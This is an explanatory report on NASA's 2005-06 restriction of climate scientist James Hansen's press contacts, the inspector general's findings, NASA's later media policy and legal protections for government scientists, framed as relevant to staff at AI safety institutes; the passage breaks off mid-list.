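# James Hansen's 2006 NASA censorship dispute and the independence of government AI safety scientists

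## How NASA's press office restricted James Hansen

In December 2005, NASA's press office refused a radio interview with the climate scientist James Hansen and ordered him to clear his dealings with reporters in advance. The case bears on how freely government scientists can speak when their findings are awkward for the administration they serve. Staff at AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, now face the same question.

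Hansen joined NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York in 1967 and had directed it since 1981. About 160 people, some on university payrolls, study past and future changes in climate at the institute, which occupies a Columbia University building in Manhattan. It is part of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in the Washington suburbs. Hansen had clashed with the White House before. In *Political Interference with Government Climate Change Science*, his written testimony to Congress, Hansen (2007) recalled that in 1989 the White House budget office required changes to a statement he was about to give the Senate. He accepted them so that he could appear, then faxed Senator Al Gore, asking to be questioned about the changed passages so that he could say whose opinion they were.

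The press office, NASA's Headquarters Office of Public Affairs, cleared news releases meant for national circulation and handled interview requests. It was run by political appointees, who are chosen by the administration in power and normally leave with it. David Mould, who took charge in June 2005, was a political appointee, and so was Dean Acosta, his deputy and press secretary. George Deutsch, a 24-year-old in his first government job, was another. Deutsch (2007) told Congress that he had come to NASA through an unpaid internship on President George W. Bush's re-election campaign. The appointees worked with career press officers, civil servants who stay on when administrations change, both at headquarters and at NASA's field centers. Those at the field centers took guidance from Washington but answered to their own directors, which explains some of the heated arguments that followed.

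### December 2005

The fullest account of these weeks is the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Summary Regarding Allegations that NASA Suppressed Climate Change Science* (2008). An inspector general investigates misconduct and mismanagement within their own agency.

On 6 December 2005 Hansen spoke to the American Geophysical Union in San Francisco. He began by saying that the views were his own, not NASA's. He said that warming of two to three degrees would eventually raise the sea by 25 meters, but that slowing the growth of greenhouse gas emissions early in the century could still prevent it. The same day his institute posted temperature figures in which 2005 was the warmest year in a century. Hansen told a reporter that the posting was premature because the institute had agreed with another federal agency to wait until 15 December.

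On 8 December a radio producer asked to interview Hansen. Press reports attributed the request to National Public Radio, but WBUR's *NASA and Global Warming* (2006) identified the program as *On Point*, made at the network's Boston affiliate. Deutsch handled the request and emailed that day that one of Hansen's superiors in NASA's science division, Mary Cleave or Colleen Hartman, would probably do the interview. On 9 December he wrote: "Senior management has asked us not to use Jim Hansen for this interview." On 12 December *On Point* replied that it would interview only Hansen, and Deutsch declined on NASA's behalf.

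The office called this the "right of first refusal," meaning that a superior could take an interview a reporter had requested with someone lower down. NASA's written rules did not include this right. They promised journalists "direct access" to the officials they wanted to interview and did not require scientists to tell the press office beforehand. Since the autumn of 2004, however, headquarters had gradually added oral rules requiring scientists to get permission for interviews and a press officer to sit in and tape them. Deutsch understood these practices to predate his time at NASA, and said that most scientists who voiced an opinion found them helpful.

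Also on 12 December, a headquarters press officer told the institute's press coordinator that there would be "dire consequences" if Hansen gave the interview. The officer later admitted making the remark and attributed it to a heated call in which the coordinator had refused to take direction from headquarters.

A dispute over the temperature data followed. On 15 December ABC's *Good Morning America* ran a story on the record year, after Hansen had given a correspondent a letter he had sent to the journal *Science*. According to Deutsch, headquarters had offered the *Los Angeles Times* another NASA climate scientist the day before, and he had said he could not confirm the record. The press office therefore had reason to complain about coordination. But the institute's coordinator had told headquarters on 12 December that the figures would attract attention, and a press officer there later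 admitted misreading the message.

That same day Mould and Acosta held a conference call with the coordinator and three of their own staff. By the coordinator's account, they ordered that:

- no one at the institute give an interview or comment until the science division and the press office had approved it;
- senior science division officials have the right of first refusal on every request;
- the institute get approval for everything it put on its website;
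- it report its scientists' speeches, data releases and meetings to headquarters.

Mould said he was "tired of Jim Hansen trying to run an independent press operation". Deutsch told the coordinator to take the temperature data off the website. The institute put it back on 16 December, with the press office's permission.

Mould and Acosta gave similar instructions by telephone to the press chief at the Goddard Space Flight Center, who thought they were singling Hansen out. The chief wrote to Hansen's supervisors that monitoring him was not the center's job. On 20 December the chief emailed Mould and Acosta a summary of their orders and asked them to confirm it, but neither replied.

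### The story comes out

Hansen testified that he decided to go public after having to take down a routine data posting. Headquarters had given its orders orally, so he wrote them down himself and went to the press. Andrew Revkin's article appeared in the *New York Times* on 29 January 2006, and NASA's leaders said they first heard of the matter from it. Gavin (2006) noted in *Hansen in the New York Times* that the chairman of the House Science Committee had intervened by the following evening. On 3 February, NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, issued a statement on scientific openness, and *On Point* finally interviewed Hansen. Griffin's statement led to a new media policy in March.

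Deutsch resigned on 7 February. His résumé stated that he had a 2003 degree from Texas A&M University, but he had left one course short of it. He called this an honest mistake, saying he had written the résumé while he still expected to graduate and had failed to update it. He also said that, as far as he could recall, he had told the people who hired him the truth. He finished the course later that year. Hansen doubted that the degree was the main reason Deutsch left, and thought his offense was leaving a paper trail.

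Griffin wrote to congressional leaders on 14 February that refusing the interview had been inappropriate and contrary to NASA policy. Two days later he told reporters that agencies should not make scientists adjust their work to a political agenda, and said "we don't think NASA's doing that" (Government Executive, *Muzzled or Misunderstood?*, 2006).

### The inquiries

Members of both parties in Congress took up the case. Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chairman of the Science Committee, wrote to Griffin to protest and had his chief of staff look into the matter. NASA assigned its own review to Shana Dale, the deputy administrator. AIP's *Concerns About NASA's Scientific Openness Appear to be Resolved* (2006) reported that Boehlert said he was satisfied at a hearing on 16 February. Senators Susan Collins, a Republican, and Joseph Lieberman, a Democrat, had also written to Griffin. In its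 reply, which Plait quoted in *NASA admits Deutsch muzzled scientist*, NASA conceded that it had "inappropriately declined" the request.

The dispute continued on 29 September 2006, when 14 senators asked NASA's inspector general for a formal investigation. While that was under way, the House Oversight Committee questioned Hansen and Deutsch under oath on 19 March 2007. In the hearing transcript, *Allegations of Political Interference with Government Climate Change Science* (2007), Representative Darrell Issa argued that every administration may set rules to keep what its agencies publish consistent and coordinated. He also told Hansen that he meant to ask about Hansen's own efforts to politicize science. According to SpaceNews, the hearing revealed little new about NASA.

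The inspector general's office reported on 2 June 2008. Its investigators had interviewed 59 witnesses, read more than 10,000 pages of documents and testimony, and forensically examined six NASA computers. They decided disputed facts on the preponderance of the evidence, accepting a claim if it was more likely true than not. Because the inquiry was administrative, not criminal, they had no grand jury subpoenas or search warrants. They spoke to one former employee of the White House science office and asked the office for further interviews, but received no decision and eventually treated this as a refusal. The inspector general was himself under scrutiny, and Brian testified at a House hearing on that subject in June 2007, in the middle of the Hansen inquiry (*Oversight Review of the Investigation of the NASA Inspector General*, 2007).

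### Who gave the order

Dale had joined NASA only in November 2005. Mould and Acosta told her that Deutsch had handled the radio request. When she met Deutsch, he admitted no wrongdoing by himself or anyone else in the office. She concluded that he had acted alone, and that became NASA's position.

The NASA Office of Inspector General disagreed, finding that the refusal was "most probably the result of a direct order" from Acosta. Emails that Deutsch wrote before there was any blame to shift supported this finding. On 8 December he reported that he had talked to "Dean" about how to break the news to Hansen. He told Hartman that he had discussed the request with "the 9th floor" of headquarters. A colleague who urged him at the time to let Hansen speak recalled him saying that Acosta had told him not to. Deutsch repeated the claim under oath. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee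 Examines Political Interference with Climate Science* (2007), he said that Acosta's main concern was "hitting our messages".

Deutsch is an imperfect witness. He had written that Cleave and Hartman were interested in doing the interview, but Cleave told investigators that she had refused it. He also testified that he never censored Hansen and did not believe anyone else at NASA had.

Acosta denied giving any such order. He said Cleave had wanted Hansen to answer the scientific questions and another official to answer the policy questions, and that Deutsch had perhaps not explained this offer fully. Cleave contradicted him here too, saying it had been clear to her that Deutsch did not want Hansen on the air for any part of the interview.

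The email of 20 December hurt Acosta most. It concerned the clearance orders, not the radio request, so it matters mainly as evidence of who was telling the truth. When congressional staff sent NASA a retyped copy on 2 February 2006, Acosta and Mould replied within 30 seconds of each other that they had never received the original. They also said the December calls had only restated an existing policy of giving headquarters a "heads-up", but the other four people on the 15 December call remembered new orders. The original email was also on Acosta's computer. It had arrived at 2:19 p.m., and someone using his account had forwarded it to the deputy press secretary for comment. The deputy sent back minor wording changes at 2:55.

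The evidence against Mould is thinner. NASA had routinely wiped the computer he used in December 2005, and his surviving email has a gap from August 2005 to January 2006. Investigators inferred that he got the message because everyone else on the address list received it. In March 2008 he gave them a memorandum dated 15 December 2005 that supported his account of the call, but he did not say when he had written it or why he had not produced it earlier. NASA's lawyers called it "simply irresponsible" to attribute the interview refusal to him, and they were largely right about that. The inspector general cited no witness who said Mould took part in the decision, relied on his support for the right of first refusal, and described him as a relatively minor participant overall.

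### How far the restriction went

The inspector general found no credible evidence that senior NASA or administration officials had directed the press office to play down climate change. This finding carries some weight for NASA's leadership, whom investigators could interview, but less for the White House, given the interviews investigators never obtained. The House Oversight Committee also investigated, and received more than eight boxes of documents from the White House's environmental council. Its *Political Interference with Climate Change Science Under the Bush Administration* (December 2007) lists as its first finding that the White House censored climate scientists. But that inquiry covered agencies across the government, and its finding does not show that anyone in the White House ordered the refusal of Hansen's radio interview.

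Hansen continued to speak to the media despite the orders. He gave about 20 interviews between December 2005 and February 2006, including one to the television program *60 Minutes*. The inspector general gave only a total for the three months, so some of these interviews may have resulted more from the scandal than from any freedom he had before it. Edward Weiler, the director of the Goddard Space Flight Center, told Hansen that he supported his media appearances and advised him to discuss science rather than policy. The plan to monitor Hansen led to no sustained monitoring apart from reports to headquarters about his media contacts, which continued into the spring.

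In his gravest charge, Hansen testified that the administration had cut NASA's budget for Earth science research by about 20 percent in early 2006, backdated to the start of the fiscal year. He regarded control of the budget as a powerful way to bring scientists into line. NASA's Earth science budget did fall by about 37 percent after inflation between 2001 and 2006, but the inspector general attributed the decline to the cost of finishing the space station and replacing the shuttle, and found no credible evidence of punishment. Spending at Hansen's institute rose from $7.5 million in 2003 to $11.8 million in 2006, though these figures include money that Congress had appropriated in earlier years and so do not rule out a cut in 2006. The institute's deputy director, who ran its finances, said NASA management had never cut the institute's budget in retaliation for anything said to the press.

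## When control over a scientist's public statements becomes suppression

Few people object to press offices editing drafts, choosing spokespeople and deciding what counts as news. US law does not define when this work becomes suppression. The NASA Office of Inspector General found no federal statute on the subject and no compelling case law, so it declined to treat suppression as a legal category and used scholars' definitions as background.

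An international society of environmental epidemiologists defines research suppression as obstructing the study or release of findings for any reason other than concern for their validity or objectivity. Brian Martin, a social scientist at the University of Wollongong in Australia, instead defines it as threatening a scientist's job, funding or ability to publish and communicate, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work or the scientist's qualifications. In *Critics of pesticides* (1996), he listed dismissals, transfers and blocked grants among the methods. The law professor Robert Kuehn drew on both definitions in *Suppression of Environmental Science* (2004). He defined suppression as preventing the creation of unwelcome data or theories, or blocking the spread of existing ones, by putting pressure or restraints on environmental scientists.

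All three definitions depend on why someone acted. Holding a press release for a week is suppression if the aim is to spare the president embarrassment, but not if it is to correct the figures. The definitions differ on what the official has to do. Kuehn's requires pressure on the scientist, so it arguably doesn't cover an official who rewrites a release without telling its author. The epidemiologists' definition is broader, but "obstructing" is an odd word for publishing a finding in misleading form, which is what much of the NASA evidence concerns. A definition that fits the case therefore has to include distortion: suppression is blocking, delaying or distorting scientific findings for reasons other than their quality.

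### The Space Act test

The inspector general used the Space Act, the 1958 law that created NASA, as its legal test. The Act directs the agency to provide for the "widest practicable and appropriate dissemination" of information about its activities and results. As the inspector general reconstructed the argument, the scientists would stress "widest" and say that delaying a climate release, cutting it down or moving it to a less prominent channel broke the law, even if a journal had already printed the paper. The press office would reply that "appropriate" let it weigh a release against shuttle flights, the agency's priorities and the goals of an elected administration.

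In comments on a draft of the findings in April 2008, NASA's lawyers argued that the Act gave the agency the "maximum possible discretion" to decide what was appropriate, and that NASA could do anything the law did not prohibit. The inspector general replied that the Act uses the word "shall", which makes dissemination a duty, not just a power.

The final text nevertheless weakened part of the draft. The draft had stated that nothing in the Act let NASA deny, alter or delay research information because it clashed with the administration's policy or image. The narrower replacement states that NASA may not intentionally distort science in the releases it chooses to issue, and that withholding worthy releases for political ends "would also appear to stretch the mandate". Elsewhere the final text still flatly rejects denying, delaying or toning down research for political reasons, so it is inconsistent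 on withholding, though it firmly opposes distortion throughout. It also acknowledges that no scientist has a right to a news release.

### Research, journals and the public

Officials can interfere with the research, keep results out of journals, or control what reaches the public. The evidence from NASA differs sharply among these three kinds of interference.

The inspector general found no sign that NASA had blocked or interfered with climate research. The budget cuts Hansen complained about would have counted as suppression under Martin's definition if they were punishment, but investigators found no evidence that they were. Auditors also surveyed 287 journal authors at four NASA centers, and none reported that NASA management had suppressed their research or that they knew of anyone this had happened to.

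That survey has limits. It was part of an audit, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Actions Needed to Ensure Scientific and Technical Information is Adequately Reviewed* (2008), which began with a complaint about export control checks at the Johnson Space Center. The audit examined the formal review of technical papers before release and did not cover the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, where several of the complaints about news releases originated. A lack of reports is also weak evidence that no suppression occurred. Investigators emailed every NASA employee and contractor asking for accounts of suppressed climate research and got 11 replies, none of them relevant, yet they later confirmed several cases of interference through interviews and documents. Still, nobody reported a blocked journal paper, and the finding about journals is probably right.

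Most of the disputed science was available in journals, at conferences or on NASA's websites, but political appointees controlled the version most likely to reach people who do not read journals. ProPublica's *NASA Report Confirms Science Distortion* therefore sums up the 2008 findings too broadly when it says that appointees inhibited the release of scientific evidence of global warming.

Investigators interviewed 15 current and former press officers who had worked on climate news, and all 15 said that NASA handled it differently from other subjects. Almost all the career press officers at headquarters understood that they had to hand-deliver climate drafts to Dean Acosta, the press secretary. Acosta and Glenn Mahone, the political appointee who ran the press office until April 2005, acknowledged sending the White House advance copies of climate releases. They said this was for information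 only and was standard for any release likely to make national news. Investigators found no direct evidence that the White House edited or approved the releases. The 15 press officers were involved in the dispute, and a subject that attracts reporters can get special handling for innocent reasons.

NASA also issued fewer climate-related releases, down from 48 of 734 in 2004 to 12 of 681 in 2005. Their share of all releases fell from 6.5 percent to 1.8 percent. A former headquarters press officer told investigators that in October 2004 Acosta had complained of "too many" climate-related drafts and wanted the Earth science press staff to do better at preventing them.

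The count does not prove that he got his way. No one has a figure for how many drafts scientists submitted, so the drop could reflect rejections, discouraged scientists or simply less to announce. The count also excludes releases that the press office turned into web features, which the public could still read. A headquarters press officer compiled the list for an internal NASA review, in an email alleging a reduction, and the totals depend on what that person considered climate-related. Two years are also too few to establish a trend. In October 2004, the last full month before the presidential election, NASA issued five climate-related releases, slightly more than that year's monthly average of four, so any general clampdown before the vote does not show in the totals.

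### Four hard cases

NASA's cancellation of a press release in 2003 was suppression by any of the definitions, if one press officer's account is right. Scientists at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) had found that leaks from mass-produced hydrogen fuel cells could reduce atmospheric ozone, and the White House was promoting hydrogen cars. The press officer, who took part in a call with a White House official, said that Mahone then canceled the release because it would conflict with the president's position. Another press officer understood that the White House science office had not had time to resolve its concerns. Mahone did not remember the episode but said it "could have happened". Caltech put out its own release the same day. NASA's cancellation was the only outright refusal of a climate or environmental release that the NASA Office of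 Inspector General could confirm.

In the harder cases, officials did things that press offices do every day.

The first is a 2005 release about the hole in the ozone layer. A scientist at the Goddard Space Flight Center proposed the title "2005 Ozone Hole Fifth Largest on Record" and an opening sentence that added that the hole was larger than in 2004. Headquarters replaced the title and opened by calling the hole "smaller than in previous years". Nobody told the scientist, who then had to answer reporters' questions about why the hole was shrinking. The inspector general called the new sentence technically correct. That judgment is generous, because the sentence was true of the four years with larger holes but false of 2004, the year most readers would compare. According to Goddard's news chief, a political appointee had reacted to the draft by asking, "Can't we say something positive,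 this is very negative." That remark makes the case for distortion strong, though the edit alone might pass for incompetence.

In the Aura case, headquarters changed only the date. NASA launched the Aura satellite in July 2004. It normally held a press conference 100 days after a launch, which in this case would have been in late October. Three people in different places recalled a conference call on which Mahone ordered a delay until after the election. One of them, a science writer, described the call in an email on 26 October, before the vote. Mahone also told a Dutch partner to go ahead with his own publicity, since American media were unlikely to cover it. NASA held the press conference on 14 December.

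Mahone singled out the Aura event for a delay of several weeks, and by several accounts he did so because of the election. A government could reasonably ban all its agencies' announcements before an election, but NASA issued a release on Antarctic warming on 6 October, so Mahone was not applying such a ban. The delay did not change Aura's results, and a few weeks' wait does little harm to science. A delay like this is still suppression, because voters did not get the findings in time for the election.

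It is unclear how often this happened. Investigators heard of at least six other delayed releases but could confirm none of them. Most of the routing sheets that should have recorded changes to the drafts were missing. NASA provided only 20, all from May 2005 or later.

The third case is much weaker. In December 2005 a scientist at Hansen's institute submitted a press release about ozone pollution's role in Arctic warming. George Deutsch, who had declined the radio request for Hansen a month earlier, replied on 10 January that NASA had already done "umpteen" releases and features on the subject. He saw no great news value in another, voted no and invited anyone who disagreed to tell him. Judging news value is a press officer's job, and someone trying to hide a finding doesn't usually invite objections. The scientist explained why the result mattered, but headquarters made no decision for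 weeks. Eventually a Goddard press officer advised settling for a web feature, calling the attempt to get a release a "waste of time".

The inspector general treated Deutsch's email as support for the view that climate scientists were better off using other channels. That may be so, but Deutsch resigned on 7 February and the draft was still waiting in early March, so he cannot be responsible for that part of the delay. The episode does show that a reputation for refusing climate releases can hold one back even when nobody refuses it, because the Goddard press officer stopped asking once he expected a no.

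The last case is the offer to put Hansen's superiors on the radio instead of him. In its favor, *On Point* would still have had a NASA official to question on climate, Hansen had presented his findings in public only days earlier, and no data disappeared. But the offer broke NASA's rules on access, and both superiors declined the interview. The substitution restrained a scientist more than it hid a finding, so it fits Kuehn's and Martin's definitions better than the ozone edit does. Whether it was justified depends on the reason, which the inspector general found was partly a fear that Hansen would discuss policy.

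### The officials' defense

Acosta and Mahone's successor, David Mould, denied that politics influenced their decisions. Mould said that the scientists did not write very well and treated a news release as a "mini science paper". He added that too many people edited each draft and that some meaning may have been lost by accident. Both men said they needed advance notice of interviews so that NASA could answer the questions that followed, and they blamed Hansen for any trouble with the process.

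Some evidence supports this. One career press officer told investigators that scientists sometimes exaggerated to promote their programs. Some of the edits came from scientists at headquarters, but the writers could not see who had made them and suspected politics. Headquarters also spoiled releases on subjects of no political interest, such as a 2005 release announcing that the Chandra observatory had discovered a new generation of stars, which astronomers already knew about.

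The inspector general found the defense less persuasive than the complaints, for two main reasons. First, the press office edited and downgraded releases on a subject it knew to be controversial without consulting the scientists, although NASA policy then required it to. An editor who only wanted clarity would have had every reason to ask the author. Second, the inspector general cited the "apparent mendacity" of one or more senior press officials. When NASA's lawyers objected to the phrase, the inspector general replied that courts accept false denials as circumstantial evidence of guilt, though not as proof on their own.

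The first reason is stronger. The suspected lies mostly concerned the orders about Hansen in December 2005, so they do little to explain why Mahone delayed the Aura event a year earlier. The fall in releases is also some evidence against the officials, because total output dropped by only 7 percent, and a general problem with volume or bad writing should have affected other subjects too. So are the edits, which made the news milder or vaguer in the confirmed climate cases. Deutsch, for example, added phrases such as "it could grow back thicker" to a draft about shrinking Arctic sea ice, and a senior scientist at headquarters helped remove them. But investigators worked from complaints, and scientists may not complain when an editor makes their results sound more important.

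The inspector general admitted having no direct evidence for the scientists' belief that officials had compromised their work for political advantage, and the finding rests on circumstantial evidence.

NASA's lawyers challenged that evidence by disputing one example, a press release about dust around a dead star. They wrote that no political appointee had touched it and that the scientist had agreed the first draft was alarmist. The inspector general replied that the problem arose with the second draft, which said that our solar system would undergo a similar process in about five billion years. Headquarters removed every reference to the sun and Earth. The career press officer who made the cuts said this was the only way to get Acosta's approval. The inspector general conceded that this was not direct political interference and classified it partly as self-censorship. That seems right, but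 it makes it hard to hold anyone responsible, because Acosta gave no order about the sun and the press officer may have misjudged what he would accept.

### The line between science and policy

The fear that Hansen would discuss policy had some basis. Voters elect the president, and the president's appointees are entitled to decide who announces the government's emissions policy. The director of a NASA institute has no authority to announce it, but he has a good claim to say what his own findings imply, since few people are better placed to know.

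Scientific and policy statements overlap in practice. In his December 2005 speech, Hansen said that slower growth in emissions could prevent a large rise in sea level. That is a conditional prediction, which other scientists can test. A call for a carbon tax would be a policy statement. A statement that a danger is serious enough to act on falls between the two, because it needs both evidence and a judgment about what matters.

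Even NASA's administrator had trouble separating science from policy. In May 2007 Michael Griffin said on National Public Radio that he had no doubt about the warming trend but was not sure it was "a problem we must wrestle with" (Michigan Public, *NASA Chief Assailed for Climate Comments*, 2007). In a NASA statement about the interview, he said the agency's job was to collect, analyze and release information, not to make climate policy. As head of the agency, Griffin had more right than Hansen to speak for the government, but whether warming is a problem worth tackling is the kind of question his press office had not wanted Hansen to answer.

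Hansen had opened his speech by saying that the views were his own, so he was not claiming to speak for NASA. That does not settle whether NASA could ask for notice. The inspector general thought listeners would reasonably infer that his views came from his work for the agency, and that NASA's leaders would have to answer for them. Advance notice is enough for that. A veto goes well beyond what they need, because it also blocks scientific answers that nobody else had offered to give. An official who wants to handle the policy questions can join the interview.

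A disclaimer does not help with news releases, because NASA issues them in its own name. If a release reverses a scientist's finding, the scientist cannot add a note saying that the views are someone else's.

### A conflict built into the press office

The inspector general traced part of the problem to how NASA had set up the office. Its political appointees had to publicize research as widely as practicable, even when it was awkward for the administration that had appointed them. One career employee recalled an appointee saying, "It's our job to make the President look good."

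The conflict was clearest in November 2004, when Mahone and Acosta told NASA's press officers to connect every release to the president's Vision for Space Exploration. Headquarters then wrote a quotation about studying the climates of other planets and attributed it to a scientist who had written about the Indian Ocean. He felt pressured to accept it and later asked NASA to withdraw the published release. The director of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory told his staff that no scientist should have to approve a statement they did not fully agree with, and headquarters dropped the demand the next day. The appointees had not removed any findings, but they were doing one of their two jobs at the expense of the other.

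Robert Cobb, NASA's inspector general, wrote in his office's *Semiannual Report* (2008) that dissemination must prevail when the two duties conflict. This helps only if someone other than the appointee decides whether they conflict, and in 2005 NASA had no formal way for scientists and press officials to settle a dispute.

Mark Bowen, who wrote *Censoring Science*, a book about the case, placed the blame higher. He argued on Daily Kos (2008) that the inspector general's own evidence showed Griffin had known about the worst of the censorship of Hansen while it was happening. There is some support for this in what a headquarters press officer told Hansen's institute on 15 December 2005, that Griffin was getting calls from the White House after ABC's story on the temperature record. But if true, this shows that Griffin knew about the story, not that he knew about the orders to restrict Hansen.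 When Griffin saw a list of alleged interference in February 2006, he wrote to a colleague, "This sickens me. We need to fix." That email does not clear him either, because the affair was already public.

Under the structural explanation, neither Griffin nor the White House needed to give an order, because appointees could work out for themselves which findings would be unwelcome. That does not excuse the appointees, and the inspector general also attributed the failures largely to a few senior people in the office. In May 2007 NASA gave Acosta's old post to a career civil servant, but Mould, a political appointee, stayed in charge. A career editor had made the cuts to the release about the dead star.

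## What protects US government scientists who speak publicly

Five days after the *New York Times* article about Hansen, NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, told all staff in *Statement on Scientific Openness* that it was not a press officer's job "to alter, filter or adjust engineering or scientific material" (Griffin, 2006). A working group of scientists, engineers, lawyers, managers and press officers then drafted a new media policy, which NASA (2006) announced on 30 March. Both the statement and the announcement listed Dean Acosta as the contact. His part in refusing Hansen's interview had not yet become public.

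On 24 August 2006, the NASA policy became a federal regulation, *Release of Information to News and Information Media* (14 CFR Part 1213).

### What NASA's policy allows

The policy applies to information for the news media, such as press releases, news features and web postings. It exempts journal papers, technical reports and conference talks.

Scientists may speak to reporters about their work and state their conclusions. They must notify their supervisor and coordinate with the press office before an interview "whenever possible, or immediately thereafter". NASA encourages them to have a press officer present to support them and confirm what they said. Journalists may interview the official they ask for if that person agrees. Under this rule, NASA could not have insisted on sending Hansen's superiors to *On Point* in his place. But the old rules also promised journalists direct access,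 and the press office ignored those rules.

NASA scientists must label views outside their official area of expertise or responsibility as their own. Only designated spokespeople may speak for NASA on policy, programs and budgets, and staff may not use government money for interviews that go beyond their official area. A climate scientist could therefore explain how emissions affect sea level, but could call for a carbon tax only as a private citizen. NASA's policy does not settle who decides whether a warning about danger falls within a scientist's expertise.

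Press officers may edit a news release for clarity, but may not change its scientific data or meaning. According to Government Executive, the earlier rules had not specifically prohibited political interference. If a scientist and a press officer disagree about accuracy, the head of the relevant NASA division decides, which is the science division for climate research. Either side can then appeal to the chief of strategic communications and the administrator's office. Griffin promised "no retribution for appealing", as Malik (2006) reported in *NASA Clarifies New Public Affairs Policy*.

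The appeal is weak in practice because scientists have no right to see the final text. In 2005, headquarters reversed a scientist's ozone release. Under the new policy, that scientist would have had a strong complaint, but might still have learned of the edit from reporters. NASA has to explain the outcome of a dispute in writing only if a field center's press director asks. The head of the press office still decides which stories NASA releases nationally, and staff must keep to schedules set by the press office and senior managers. Despite a general promise of timely release, these rules allow a delay like the one to the Aura press conference.

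The regulation warns employees that they may face discipline or prosecution for releasing restricted information, but it sets no penalty for a press officer who distorts a finding. NASA adopted it without public comment because it concerned internal procedure, and a later administrator could presumably amend it the same way.

### Early reactions

*Atmosphere of Pressure* (2007), a study by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists and the Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, called NASA's policy a model for other agencies, though "far from perfect". It noted that more than 140 NASA employees had signed a statement applauding Griffin, but objected that the policy gave scientists no right of final review and did not respect whistleblower law. Hansen was "reasonably happy" with the draft policy but disappointed by its ambiguity, according to a 2006 *News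 & Views* item.

Because of this ambiguity, even the policy's critics read it differently. *Atmosphere of Pressure* said that scientists still needed approval for interviews. A year later, Donaghy, Grifo and colleagues (2008), in *Freedom to Speak Methodology*, graded the media policies of 15 agencies for the Union of Concerned Scientists and found no such requirement at NASA. The later reading is better, since a scientist can give notice after an interview. Griffin also told staff that having a press officer present was "not an absolute requirement", though he thought going without one was risky. But the Government Accountability Project's *Illegal Restrictions on Speech to Continue* (2006) was right that staff need clearance before releasing written material.

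In a survey for *Atmosphere of Pressure*, 61 percent of the NASA climate scientists who answered agreed that recent changes in openness policy had improved the environment for their research. At the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had announced a commitment to openness without changing its restrictive policy, 17 percent agreed. The comparison suggests that NASA's new rules helped more than a statement of commitment alone would have, but the survey went out only about three months after Griffin announced the rules. The same share of NASA respondents also reported falling job satisfaction, and many complained of budget cuts.

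In the 2008 grades, NASA's written policy earned a B, with full marks for not requiring approval of interviews. But when Donaghy and colleagues asked scientists whether they needed approval in practice, NASA scored 1.9 out of 5, where 2.5 is neutral and a lower score means more restriction. Only 55 of the 568 NASA scientists they contacted completed the survey, so their answers may not be representative. Still, the score suggests that some scientists worked under the old unwritten rule, or believed they did.

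In June 2008 the NASA Office of Inspector General reported no complaints of suppression under the new policy, but described its appeal process as "yet-to-be-tested". The lack of complaints was weak evidence that the policy worked, because NASA's scientists had not complained through formal channels before 2006 either. Robert Jacobs, a career official, had taken over Acosta's old post, but the regulation gives the final say on national releases to the head of the office.

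### NASA's policy in 2025 and 2026

The policy has remained in place through four changes of president and was still in force in June 2026, according to *§ 1213.100 Scope* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. A NASA web page updated in December 2025 has nearly identical text.

On 14 January 2026 NASA released its annual temperature figures with a statement that did not mention climate change, emissions or fossil fuels (Gilliver, 2026). The previous year's statement had attributed warming to human activities, according to *NASA reports record heat but omits reference to climate change* (AFP, 2026). Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the research group Berkeley Earth, told AFP that nearly all federal climate scientists had had to censor themselves about human influence on the climate, although much of the research continued.

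NASA did publish the data, and the policy does not require a news release to explain the cause of a trend. If an editor deleted the explanation from a scientist's draft, the scientist could appeal by arguing that the deletion changed the draft's meaning, but a scientist who left the explanation out to avoid trouble would have no edit to appeal. Hausfather works outside the government, so his remark is not direct evidence of what happened inside NASA, but the change from one year to the next is hard to explain by the science.

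A second episode may have been more serious. In July 2025 Reuters quoted a letter alleging that Brian Hughes, NASA's chief of staff, had ordered science programs to stop issuing press releases about new results if the president's budget proposed canceling those programs. Cowing (2025), in *NASA Chief of Staff Action Items*, pointed out that this would keep the public from hearing what the programs could still produce. Hughes was a senior political appointee, according to the House Science Committee Democrats (2026). If the allegation is true, the order was suppression, because it blocked releases based on the budget rather than the quality of the results. It would also be hard to reconcile with the policy's promise of timely and complete release. A scientist could appeal, but the final appeal goes to the office of the administrator, whose chief of staff allegedly gave the order.

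### Protections beyond NASA's policy

Other protections come from the Constitution, Congress and the White House. They differ most in how easily a new administration can remove them.

| Protection | Who can use it | What it covers | Who enforces it | Can a new administration withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's media policy | NASA staff | Interviews and news releases about their work | NASA's managers | Yes, by amending the regulation |
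| First Amendment | All public employees | Speech as a private citizen on matters of public concern | The courts | No |
| Whistleblower law of 2012 | Most federal employees | Reports of censorship linked to illegality, serious misconduct or danger | The Office of Special Counsel, the Merit Systems Protection Board and the courts | No, but it can move some jobs outside the law |
| Career job protection | Most career staff after a trial period | Dismissal without good cause | The Merit Systems Protection Board and the courts | Partly, by reclassifying jobs |
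| Scientific integrity policies | Staff of each agency | Political interference in research and how officials report it | Officials within the agency | Yes |
| Commerce Department communications order | Department staff, including those at NIST | Public statements about research and official business | Department managers | Yes |

The Supreme Court narrowed the constitutional protection on 30 May 2006, two months after NASA announced its policy. Richard Ceballos, a prosecutor in Los Angeles, had written a memo questioning a search warrant and claimed his superiors punished him for it. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* the Court ruled against him five to four. It held that public employees who make statements as part of their official duties are "not speaking as citizens for First Amendment purposes", so the Constitution does not shield them from discipline for what they say. The majority reasoned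 that a public employer needs control over work it has commissioned. The dissenters thought the public's interest in hearing about official wrongdoing could sometimes outweigh that need.

*Garcetti* limits protection for government scientists because explaining their findings is often part of their job. A NASA scientist who gives an interview as a NASA scientist is probably speaking officially, so those statements get the least protection even though the public has the most reason to trust them. A speech that scientists give on their own time with a disclaimer has a better claim to protection, although a court would still weigh it against any harm to the agency's work. The ruling also weakens the Government Accountability Project's argument that NASA's clearance rule violated the First Amendment, at least for official statements.

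### Reporting censorship

Congress filled part of this gap in the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012, which protects employees from retaliation for reporting censorship of research, analysis or technical information. The Act defines censorship as any effort to "distort, misrepresent, or suppress" such material. This is close to the definition of suppression that fits the NASA case, but the Act adds a second condition. The employee must reasonably believe that the censorship is causing, or will cause, one of the following:

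- a violation of a law, rule or regulation;
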